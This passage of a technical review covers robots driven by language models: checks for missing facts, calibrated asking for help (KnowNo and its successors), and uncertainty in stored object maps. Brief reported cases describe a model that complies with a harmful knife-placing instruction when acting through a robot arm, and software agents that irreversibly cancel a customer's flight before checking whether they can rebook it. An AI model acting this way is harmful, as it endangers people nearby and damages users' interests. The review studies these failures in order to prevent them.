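2. Language models skip this check, even with access to a procedure that requires it.
3. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain the failure, so the fault is architectural.
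4. A system that reasons explicitly should keep authority over monitoring, diagnosis and the choice of action, while language models handle language.

They also argue that a robot can't be certified if its model performs the check in some trials and skips it in others, because nobody can predict or bound its failures. OntoAgent runs the same way each time and records every decision.

It is plausible that robots need this check, but the ship task is weak evidence for it. With the procedures available, the models acted prematurely in 18 of 30 trials and completed the task in 25, so in at least 13 trials they acted prematurely and still succeeded. Driving to a storeroom without a description of the part wastes a trip at worst. The case is stronger when an action is hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that cancelled a customer's flight before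 discovering that they could not book the replacement.

Acting without needed facts causes only some failures. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures in a text-based simulation of household tasks and traced eight to this cause.

### Do language models really skip the check?

The comparison is too small to show how often any one model skips the check. A model that acted prematurely 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing five trials without doing so. The models also ran at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable, so five trials of one model provide less information than five independent tests.

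The scenario also favours OntoAgent, because its builders designed the task around its abilities and used its behaviour as the standard. Its 0% score for premature action therefore follows from the design, whereas the models' scores were measured. The diagnosis measure has a similar problem, because it penalises a model for reading the service log before suggesting a cause, even though many mechanics might consider that sensible.

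GPT-5 Mini never retrieved a procedure, so its trials can't show that a model ignores a procedure it has read. The results for Opus 4.6 are better evidence of that. GPT-5 Mini's behaviour still improved, which Oruganti and colleagues attribute to its general instructions.

Other experiments nevertheless show the same habit. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four older models planning puzzles in which one impossible action ended the attempt. The instructions advised querying the current state when unsure, but the models did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The best model solved 77.5% of the solvable puzzles when it wrote out a whole plan first, and 40% when it acted step by step. In the step-by-step version, it could still have written a whole plan and then carried it out, so the extra failures came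 from how it acted rather than from the puzzles.

Newer models can still act without knowing what they have been asked to do. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description in a simulated household with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol took an action in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the preceding steps suggested an obvious next move, such as opening a cupboard the model had just reached, and 28.9% when the model still had a choice to make.

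*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models that operate a computer for a user who leaves some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarification question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. A list of preconditions helps by prompting a question when something is missing and identifying what to ask about.

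### Is the fault architectural?

"Architectural" could refer to the language model itself or to the software that runs it, and the evidence points more towards the software. Language models are capable of the check, since 12 of the 30 trials with the procedures included it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user during underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that how often models ask for clarification also varies substantially with the software around them.

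The software around a model can affect whether a robot acts on a harmful instruction. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model refused an instruction to put a knife in a basket of toys that children reach into. When the same model controlled a robot arm and received the same instruction, it reached for the knife. The paper attributes this to a control loop with no step at which the model considers harm, and proposes asking the model about harm before the first movement.

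Querying the same model again may not be enough when the missing fact is outside its context. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic, a second call to the model to review each proposed action. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable puzzles with the critic and 67% without it. The critic received the same history as the model that proposed the action and could not query the current state. A robot that doesn't know what a thermostat looks like needs to check its records or ask its partner.

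Training might also help, although Oruganti and colleagues argue that it would not, because explicit instructions are a stronger intervention than training examples and had already failed. But they did not test a model trained for the task, and training might change habits that interfere with following instructions. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on example tasks reduced models' attention to the task description. Adding a training penalty to counter this raised one small model's success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a household agent to ask which cup a person wants before fetching it. These results suggest that training can change the behaviour, but a gain of five points falls far short of the guarantee that a safety-critical robot needs.

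### Enforcing the checks outside the model

Even if the check has to sit outside the language model, the model can still do the planning instead of a cognitive architecture. In *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the plan but has no control over the robots. A conventional program, the Robot Orchestrator, inspects each step immediately before execution. It confirms that the robot has the required skill, the details match the user's request, the step comes next in the agreed workflow, the step's preconditions hold, and any value the step needs from another robot has arrived.

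They tested this with a simulated drone that finds a victim and a rover that drives to the spot. They also tested a humanoid that loads objects onto a four-legged robot, using software stand-ins for the machines. Each test had 20 missions, eight with deliberate faults, and GPT-5.4 mini was the planner in both. The table gives the share of steps that were invalid but still reached a robot or its stand-in.

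| What the system had | Drone and rover | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 53% | 94% |
| Model with a list of skills | 23% | 29% |
| Model with skills and workflow rules | 23% | 26% |
| The same information, with rules enforced | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of having to obey them, much as the ship experiment tried to do. For a stricter test, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues ran identical plans from the humanoid missions with and without enforcement. Of the 35 steps, 9 were invalid and went through without enforcement, while no invalid steps went through with it. Because the plans were identical, the improvement can't have come from better planning.

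Some of the blocked steps would have filled a knowledge gap with a guess. In one fault, the drone detected the victim but transmitted a corrupted position. Without enforcement, the language model estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. With enforcement, the Orchestrator blocked the move because there was no valid position.

More information also made some errors harder to notice. When a user asked for a red cube to go to "the rooftop helipad", which was not a registered location, the model with the full set of rules chose a registered drop-off point instead. A check that tested only whether the destination existed would have passed this step. The Orchestrator caught the error because it also compares the destination with the user's words.

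The zeros in the table need the same caution as OntoAgent's. The researchers chose faults that the Orchestrator had rules for, and with so few steps the true rates could be as high as 8% and 10%. They ran only two trials on physical robots. The results still weaken the last step of the argument for symbolic authority, because the invalid steps stopped even though a language model still did the planning. Together, the two projects support the narrower claim that the language model should not decide whether the check takes place.

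One advantage of OntoAgent over the Orchestrator is that it turns an unmet precondition into a question. The Orchestrator allows one revision of the plan and otherwise refuses and reports the problem. Since the refusal includes what is missing, a language model could plausibly turn it into a question for the human, but the experiments did not test this. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a controller that instead chooses which missing preconditions to check in the world. It can use a model's predictions to discard weak plans, but it commits to a plan only on the basis of observed facts.

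### What the checks miss and what they cost

A precondition check covers only what somebody has encoded. OntoAgent asked what the thermostat looked like because its script required a description. If the script did not mention whether the part fits this engine, the robot would not ask. The check can also pass when the stored information is wrong, for example if someone moved the thermostats last week and the robot's memory still has the old location. And if Daniel's description fits two parts on the shelf, the check passes, but the robot still can't tell which part he wants.

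*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that blocks household actions whose preconditions fail, such as picking up an object before finding it. On an independent benchmark, the checker made smaller models' plans easier to execute but no more likely to achieve the right goal.

Encoding the knowledge takes a lot of work. *HARMONIC* (2024) reports that OntoAgent's resources contain 9,000 concepts and about 25,000 senses of English words and phrases. In their 2025 paper, Oruganti and colleagues call the need to expand this knowledge the core limitation of their approach, and they are developing tools that use language models to help. They also report that writing the plain-English procedures for the six models took about as much effort and expertise as encoding the knowledge formally. They argue that, for the same effort, a builder should prefer the system that gives guarantees.

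That reasoning applies when a robot needs everything OntoAgent provides, but checks alone can take much less code and computing time. Bui and colleagues' checker is about 250 lines of code and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan. In simulation it blocked 206 invalid actions across four models. Bui and colleagues could also recover most of its rules automatically from records of which actions had succeeded, 14 of 16 in the original simulator and 13 of 16 in unfamiliar houses. But the rules cover only a few actions, such as picking up, placing and opening, and the checker helped little when planners already proposed few invalid actions. A checker for a ship's engine room would need many more rules, and learning them from failed actions would be riskier there than in a simulator.

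A language model could instead suggest what the stored knowledge lacks. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), the model proposes missing facts as hypotheses, and a formal planner has the robot verify them. This uses the model's broad knowledge without treating its guesses as true, but in the current version the task instruction still has to specify what kind of knowledge is missing.

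## Asking when several interpretations remain possible

A robot can't use precondition checks to determine which of two matching thermostats Daniel wants. The robot could ask whenever its language model's confidence falls below a cutoff, but a cutoff that suits one model may be useless for another.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method in which a language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then uses past cases to set a probability cutoff that meets the user's chosen error rate, and discards the actions below it. If one action remains in this prediction set, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. Many later planners build on KnowNo or use it as the standard of comparison.

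### From an instruction to scored options

KnowNo gives a language model a text prompt containing a list of the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. In one of the kitchen scenes, the counter holds a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, the robot faces two closed drawers, and the person asks it to put the Coke in the drawer. The model writes four different next actions, including one for each drawer. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which letter is correct and records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

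Scoring the single letter that labels each option avoids penalising long options. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on the probabilities of whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help more often in all three simulated settings. In the setting where option length varied most, it asked about every instruction, compared with 79% when it used letters.

The software also uses the prediction set to form the question. In a food-sorting task, the two remaining options might be to put the peanut butter on the plate for liked foods or on the plate for disliked ones. The software can then ask, "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

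### Deriving the threshold

Conformal prediction needs calibration cases, which are past instructions for which somebody has recorded the right option. Each case gets a score that is high when the model gave the right option little probability:

s = 1 − p(right option)

With N cases and a chosen error rate ε, one sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

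where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 20%, k is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If the 16th smallest score is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When a person says "hand me the wrench", the model gives 0.45 to the small wrench, 0.40 to the large one, 0.10 to the pliers and 0.05 to "an option not listed here". Both wrenches are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the model had given 0.85 to the small wrench, the other options would have shared only 0.15, and the robot would have picked up the small wrench without asking.

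The new instruction also has a score, but the robot can't compute it without knowing the right option. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked together. With probability 16/20, or 80%, it falls in one of the first 16 places and is no larger than q. The right option then has a probability of at least 1 − q, so it is in the set. (Ties between scores can only raise the 80%.) The share of cases in which the set contains the right option is called coverage.

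This argument works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it requires enough cases. With only 19 cases, an error rate below 5% would require a 20th score that doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option.

The 80% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. About one set in a hundred would give a true coverage below 56% if each set had 19 cases, or below about 75% if each had 400. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and set a stricter error rate, which gave them a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set that met their target. Labelling the cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

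### What overconfidence does to the threshold

Suppose that in four of the 19 calibration cases, the model was nearly certain of a wrong option and gave the right one a probability of only 0.02. Those cases have scores of 0.98 and rank 16th to 19th, so the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.02. The method now maintains its coverage by asking about nearly every instruction. For a new instruction with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, it asks a question with all four options.

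*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports an extreme case of this with Gemma3-1B, a small language model that had to choose among six actions at each step of a simulated task. Before further training, it gave high confidence to a wrong action on every test question. Calibration for 95% coverage therefore set the threshold so low that all six actions always stayed in the set, and the robot needed help at every step. Ren and colleagues found a milder case when they replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured options labelled D and E whatever their content. KnowNo still reached its target for correct plans, but it asked a question on 86% of instructions, up from 67%.

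Three such errors among the 19 cases would not change the 16th score. The threshold would stay at 0.3 because the chosen error rate allows a few bad cases. If the model later gives 0.97 to the wrong wrench and 0.02 to the right one, the set contains only the wrong wrench, and the robot picks it up without asking. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens but cannot detect individual cases.

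A person may also misread what a set with one option means. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out that coverage is an average over all cases and does not have to hold for sets of a particular size. A robot with 80% coverage could include the intended action in its set nearly every time it asks, but be right less than 80% of the time when it acts without asking. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measured this for KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 simulated kitchen instructions. The set contained the intended action 84.5% of the time, close to the 85% target, but when KnowNo acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. These errors are the dangerous ones for a person working beside the robot, who gets no question as a warning.

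### Tests in simulation and on physical robots

In simulation, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm rearrange coloured blocks and bowls in response to three kinds of unclear instruction. Some used an odd name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Others were vague about number ("a few blocks") or position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had one side in mind). With 200 trials of each kind and a target of 85%, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than five alternatives. It asked for help with 18% of the instructions with odd names, 79% of those with vague numbers and 69% of those with vague positions.

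One alternative, Simple Set, used the same probabilities without calibration. It added options from most to least probable until their combined probability passed the target. At some levels of success, KnowNo reduced requests for help by up to 24% compared with Simple Set.

The physical tests used three robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but had only partial information about them. A mobile robot fetched and disposed of objects in an office kitchen. A two-armed robot had to work out which arm to use, for example when a person asked for a mango without saying where they were standing.

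| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of instructions |
| Two arms | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 trials | 92% of instructions |

Without help, the robot had a correct plan in 41% of the sorting trials and 62% of the kitchen trials, so the questions made a large difference. However, a plan counts as correct whenever the person can pick the right action from the set. A robot that asked every time and always listed the right action would score 100%, so the success rates mean little without the help rates. The robot asked a question in 92% of the sorting trials, which was probably reasonable because it had no other way to learn whether the person liked peanut butter.

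In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, which met the target, but it completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses, and its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 75%, so failed movements account for nearly all of the gap.

The sorting task needed extra mathematics because it involves several steps. If each of five steps kept the right action with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the robot would keep it throughout only 77% of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action changes the scene for the next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the step at which the model gave the right action the lowest probability. A threshold low enough to keep the right action at that step also keeps it at every other step, so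 the target applies to the complete plan.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated in one kitchen is not guaranteed to work in a workshop, or in the same kitchen after the owner buys several new appliances, though it may still work. When Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, it achieved 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5, against a target of 85%. With only 100 scenes, GPT-3.5's five-point shortfall could be chance.

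Even when the cases match, coverage can differ between kinds of instruction. A robot with 80% coverage overall might have 95% when people name objects and 50% when they point out locations. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) addresses the same problem in image search, where a single threshold gives uneven coverage, by computing a separate threshold for each type of query. A robot could do the same for instructions about tools, places and quantities. Each type would need its own calibration cases, and those for rare but hazardous requests would be the hardest to collect.

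The right action also has to be among the candidates. "An option not listed here" partly addresses omissions, because the person can supply the missing action if that option stays in the set. But it stays only if the model gives it enough probability, and the model generates its list from a text description of the scene. If the camera missed the second wrench, the description omits it, and nothing in the description indicates that anything is missing.

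Calibration also assumes that each past case has a definite right answer. But two people labelling cases of "clean this table thoroughly" might disagree about when the robot should stop. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that standard conformal prediction may miss its target when labels are ambiguous. One remedy it describes is to score each calibration case several times, using different people's labels.

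Finally, the person has to answer correctly. If the robot asks about 67% of instructions and the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, success could fall by nearly seven percentage points, and the calibration would not reflect the loss. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo on this point and adds that KnowNo does nothing to make its questions easy to answer.

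### When a lucky guess counts as success

KnowNo's guarantee concerns whether the robot does what the person wanted, not whether it recognises that an instruction is ambiguous. Ren and colleagues report a trial in which the person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant. The researchers attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. Had the person meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

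Such biases help when they match the calibration cases and the user's habits. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods like KnowNo recognise ambiguity itself, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ by a few words. In one pair, the clear instruction is to fill "the glass food storage container" with honey, and the ambiguous one omits "glass" when there is also a plastic container. The scenes contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's own data.

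KnowNo failed this test in two ways. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it never asked, even when the instruction was ambiguous. With Llama-2-7B, it asked about 58% of the clear instructions and 56% of those that depended on the person's preference. With Llama-3-8B, it asked about 52% and 50%. Its questions therefore did not indicate which instructions were unclear.

Ivanova and colleagues say the GPT models didn't ask questions because they put nearly all the probability on one option. That can't be the whole explanation, since calibration should lower the threshold until the sets include the right option often enough. The target was 80%, yet with GPT-4 the sets contained only 9% of the keywords that identified the right action, even for clear instructions. Keyword matching measures coverage only roughly, but such a wide gap suggests there was also a problem with generating the options or calibrating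 them. When the team ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on the original KnowNo kitchen data, the results were close to the published ones, with 79% success and questions on 80% to 85% of instructions.

All four models are now old, so the experiment shows little about how current ones would score. But it shows that good results on short instructions with three objects in view may not carry over to a realistic kitchen.

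### Better scores before calibration

A calibrated robot makes up for poor scores by asking more questions, so improving the scores should reduce needless ones. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's probabilities with an estimate of whether each action is feasible, which lowers the score of an option involving an absent object. In tests by Ivanova and colleagues, an early version of this method also never asked questions when it ran on the GPT models.

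Introspective planning has the model reason about the ambiguity before it assigns probabilities to the options. Liang and colleagues collected 400 tasks for which people had marked all the valid options, then had the model explain why those options were valid. For each new instruction, the planner adds the three most similar tasks and their explanations to the prompt. The model reasons about the new options in the same style, and the planner applies conformal prediction to the resulting probabilities, as in KnowNo.

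They also tried a version without calibration, in which the model lists the options it classifies as valid. The table gives GPT-4's results on the 200 kitchen instructions. The two calibrated methods had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contained the intended action | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
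| Asked when the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong when it acted without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set matched the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

Reasoning first almost eliminated needless questions. It also made the robot right more often when it acted without asking, although more than a fifth of those actions were still wrong. The questions improved too. If a person asks for a soda and both Coke and Sprite are available, the robot is right to ask which one they want, but an apple doesn't belong among the options. The share of option sets with an option that didn't fit the instruction fell from 51.0% to 27.5%.

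In the last column, the version with no guarantee did better on nearly every measure than the version calibrated with conformal prediction. One likely reason is that the calibrated version requires the options' probabilities to sum to 1. When Coke and Sprite are equally valid, neither can score much above 0.5, and a threshold low enough to keep both may also include the apple. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly treats the options as mutually exclusive. They tried calibrating over whole combinations of options instead, but the sets became too large to be useful.

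Testing an uncalibrated planner also gives some assurance. If it succeeds on 193 of 200 new instructions, one can be 95% confident that its true success rate on similar instructions is above roughly 93%. Conformal prediction relies on the same assumption of similarity, but it lets the user choose the success rate beforehand and still works with a weak model. When Ren and colleagues had PaLM-2L write its own list without introspection, it succeeded on only 35% of the instructions with loose positions. A team with a strong current model should probably test a written list before assuming that it needs calibrated probabilities.

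### Training the model to need fewer questions

Wang and colleagues retrained the model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for giving the right action a high probability. They added a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains both the right action and another action. The penalty pushes the other action's probability below the threshold for inclusion in the set, and they recalculated that threshold periodically as the model changed.

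In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of steps needing help from 100% to 12.7%, and the added penalty lowered it to 9.7%. Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary fine-tuning, which taught it the task. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any help from 41.2% to 49.8%. It made more difference on 80 missions with different objects and a smaller grid, where it cut the share of steps needing help from 11.7% to 6.0%. Coverage on those missions stayed above 95%, although the theory didn't guarantee this because the calibration cases came from the original grid world.

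These missions were fairly explicit, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The questions therefore mostly reflected the model's weakness as a planner, and training could remove them without harm. If an instruction fits two wrenches, however, the same penalty might teach the model to favour whichever wrench the training data labelled correct. The robot would then ask less because it had acquired a bias like the one towards top drawers. The experiment did not test this.

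### Sets that reflect what the robot can do

A prediction set may contain two options because the instruction fits both, or because the model is uncertain how to carry out a clear instruction. KnowNo responds the same way in both cases. *CATWAY* (2026) distinguishes them by having a language model estimate the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, build the options from movements the robot might make. The robot's control policy proposes several action sequences, and a learned model of the world predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, such as a block ending up in the back right hole, and then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". After calibration, if only one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several remain, it asks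 the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and later learns from the correction. In ambiguous scenarios, the method improved on earlier systems without calibration by 30%.

The calibration used by Yuan and colleagues also addresses lucky guesses. When several actions would satisfy an instruction, KnowNo scores a calibration case by the acceptable action with the highest probability, so the set needs to contain only one of them. Yuan and colleagues use the acceptable action with the lowest probability, which lowers the threshold until the set tends to include them all. If the model favoured the top drawer, this rule would lower the threshold further to keep the middle drawer in the set. The larger sets lead the robot to ask more questions, including some where the person would have been happy with either drawer.

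*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting help according to whether whole tasks succeed, so the calibration also accounts for failures of movement.

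## Doubt about what the robot has seen and remembered

A robot that mistakes a wrench for pliers in one camera frame may correct itself in the next. But if it saves the wrong label in its map, the mistake can last as long as the map does, and later plans and answers will rely on it. In *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory*, Zewe (2026) gives the example of a person asking a robot to fetch a wall-mounted defibrillator from down the hall. If the robot has stored the defibrillator as a fire extinguisher, the robot may be unable to find it.

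If someone instead asks the same robot for a fire extinguisher, the mistake could be harder to notice. The robot's map supplies a location and a description, so a precondition check passes and the robot sets off for the defibrillator. The stored text doesn't show that the original view was distant or partly blocked.

Ko, Su and colleagues (2024) noted in *Context-Aware Replanning with Pre-explored Semantic Map for Object Navigation* that robots using such maps generally assumed the maps were right. Their method estimated a map's uncertainty from confidence scores and agreement between views, and the robot used the estimate to revise its route. UQ-DAAAM, a newer MIT system described in *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026), uses similar signals to find and rewrite individual entries in the map.

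### Finding the doubtful entries

UQ-DAAAM extends DAAAM, a mapping system introduced in *Describe Anything, Anywhere, at Any Moment* (2025). DAAAM divides video from a colour-and-depth camera into objects and tracks each one from frame to frame. It then picks a frame in which the object is large and central, and a vision-language model writes a caption for the object. DAAAM stores the caption in a three-dimensional map that also records time.

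A single caption gives the system nothing to compare, so UQ-DAAAM picks three frames for each object and captions them separately. It takes the average probability p that the captioning model gave to the tokens in each caption, and turns it into a weight:

γ = exp(1 − p)

Captions generated with less confidence add more to the measure of doubt. A caption with an average token probability of 0.9 has a weight of 1.11, and one with 0.6 has 1.49.

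To measure agreement, a text encoder turns each caption into a vector, which is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. Captions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system gives every arrow a length of one, multiplies it by the caption's weight, and measures the volume that the arrows span. With the weighted arrows as the columns of a matrix Z, the uncertainty score is

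u = ln det(ZᵀZ + λI)

where λ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. For two captions with similarity c, the determinant is roughly γ₁²γ₂²(1 − c²). If both captions have an average token probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9, the score is −1.26. Reducing the similarity to 0.5 raises the score to 0.11. Keeping the similarity at 0.9 but reducing the token probabilities to 0.6 raises it to −0.06, so either signal can produce a high score. The system then rescales the scores using statistics from separate data.

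One object in the tests was a dark shape on a rooftop. Its first three captions included a squirrel and a security camera, and its rescaled score of 0.843 was high enough for the system to flag the entry.

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone used separate data to set a threshold that would flag the most uncertain fifth of objects. On the seven test recordings, it flagged 6,324 of 18,298 objects, about 35%. A team using the method in a new place would probably have to set the threshold again.

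### Better views and a new description

For each flagged object, UQ-DAAAM looks for other frames that show the object. It chooses among them using DAAAM's existing measure of view quality, which favours frames where the object is large and central. Choosing the frame most likely to reduce the score would be ideal, but it would require captioning all of them. It captions up to two more frames and stops early if the score falls below the threshold.

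The extra frames of the rooftop object gave a more frontal view, and the captioning model now described a dark gray, cylindrical chimney. The score fell to 0.686. A language model then merged the captions into one description, and the squirrel no longer appeared in the map. The rules for merging favour later views when captions conflict and forbid any fact that appears in none of the captions.

If the captions still conflict, the new entry can include both possibilities. The first captions of a distant animal sculpture described a person, a landscape painting and a mannequin. The extra views showed an animal, but the captioning model labelled it a giraffe in one and a horse in the other, so the stored description is of something that appears to be a giraffe or a horse. A robot with an entry like this can tell a person that it is unsure.

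The paper also proves that a higher-quality view is at least as likely to lower the uncertainty score as a lower-quality one. The proof assumes that higher-quality views tend to produce captions that are more confident or closer to the earlier ones. This guarantee is narrower than the paper's subtitle might suggest, and it doesn't bound the chance that the final label is wrong.

The score can even fall when a new caption contradicts the old ones. Adding a caption changes the score by

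ln(γ² + λ − η)

where η measures how much of the new weighted caption the earlier captions already explain. At an average token probability of 0.9, the score falls whenever they explain more than about 18% of it. Captions that name different objects could overlap that much by mentioning the same colour and shape. Some of the reduction in uncertainty may therefore come from having another caption, whatever it describes.

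### What the reported results measure

InternetUA's *Роботи зможуть виправляти власні спогади* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of MIT's announcement, reports that the process resolved the uncertainty for 92% of objects, needed about two extra captions per object, and improved object recognition accuracy by 5%. All three figures have a basis in the paper, but each needs qualifying.

The paper's 92.3% is the share of flagged objects whose score fell below the threshold. The share was 34.2% when the system used its extra captions on objects with poor views and 5.6% when it chose objects at random. Those two methods ignored the score, so many flagged objects presumably received no extra caption. The comparison shows that the choice of objects matters, but not how many of the new descriptions are correct.

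The system generated an average of 1.32 extra captions per flagged object, and at most two. The initial stage adds more captioning than this, because UQ-DAAAM starts with three captions per object where DAAAM used one. The mapping still ran at 13.5 frames per second, faster than the camera's 10. However, the system captioned the extra views while shutting down after each recording, so a robot using this version would not have the corrections during a task.

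The accuracy gain concerns answers to questions, not object labels. A language model used the finished map to answer descriptive questions about outdoor recordings up to 36 minutes long, and its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 76.1%. The paper also reports what happened when the system chose objects for extra views in other ways:

| How the system chose objects for extra views | Correct answers |
|---|---|
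| No extra views | 71.1% |
| At random | 71.6% |
| Low token probability | 71.4% |
| Poor view quality | 73.8% |
| Disagreement score without token probability | 75.2% |
| Full UQ-DAAAM score | 76.1% |

Choosing by token probability alone was no better than choosing at random. Adding token probability to the disagreement score gained about one percentage point, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. Some of the improvement also came from starting with three captions, since merging only those gave 72.8%.

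Answers about location improved less evenly. The average position error fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres overall, but rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest recordings.

### Errors that every view repeats

The captioning model's confidence is the easiest signal of perceptual doubt to obtain, but it depends on the same model that made the mistake. A model can confidently describe a squirrel when the object is actually a chimney. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that a model may even interpret a scene confidently without having viewed the relevant region.

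Disagreement reveals more because it shows whether an interpretation stays the same when the view or wording changes. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a robot that checks facts, such as whether a cup is on a table, by asking a vision-language model the same yes-or-no question in several phrasings. The robot takes inconsistent answers as a sign that it can't see well enough. The model then suggests a better direction to look from, and the robot moves there.

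Captions can also disagree without any being wrong, as when one view of a mug shows its handle and another its logo. When Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone chose objects by a simpler measure of how far the captions differed, accuracy was only 73.7%.

A worse problem arises when the captioning model makes the same error from every view. If it mistakes the defibrillator for a fire extinguisher from the left, the right and the front, the captions agree, the score stays low and UQ-DAAAM never flags the entry. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone acknowledge this limit. In one of their examples, which comes close to it, a sharper view of a bicycle rack led the model to describe a phone booth with a sliding glass door, yet the score fell slightly, from 0.891 to 0.822.

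One model generates the three captions, often from similar frames, so their errors tend to coincide. This makes them weaker evidence than three captions with independent errors. If the errors were independent and each caption were wrong 20% of the time, all three would be wrong in only 0.8% of cases.

A robot can also become overconfident by treating similar frames as separate evidence. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and each frame favours "fire extinguisher" by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds from three frames gives 64 to 1, or 98% confidence, even if the frames are nearly identical. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking a moving average of the probabilities when a robot sees the same scene again. The average here would stay at 80%.

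### A second model that predicts mistakes

A separate model can catch a repeated error if it has learned where the first model tends to fail. Roboticists call this introspective perception, and Daftry and colleagues described an early version in 2016. In 2019 the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Introspective Radar Odometry* said that any mobile robot needs this ability to recognise its own uncertainty in order to navigate.

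Zhang, Hu and colleagues apply the idea to vision-language models that pick out the object a person has described. Their second model keeps a collection of past images and descriptions for which people have marked the right object. For each new request, it finds the past cases most similar in wording and appearance and estimates how often the vision-language model was right in them, giving the closest cases the most weight. It doesn't need access to the vision-language model's internal probabilities.

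Suppose someone asks for hairspray, and the vision-language model selects a can of disinfectant. In seven similar past cases, the model also classified an object as matching the description, but it was right in only four. A second model, which uses these cases to estimate whether the first is right, would put the chance of a match near 57%, regardless of the first model's confidence or how many views it had. The second model also reports separately whether its uncertainty comes from mixed results in similar cases or from too few similar cases.

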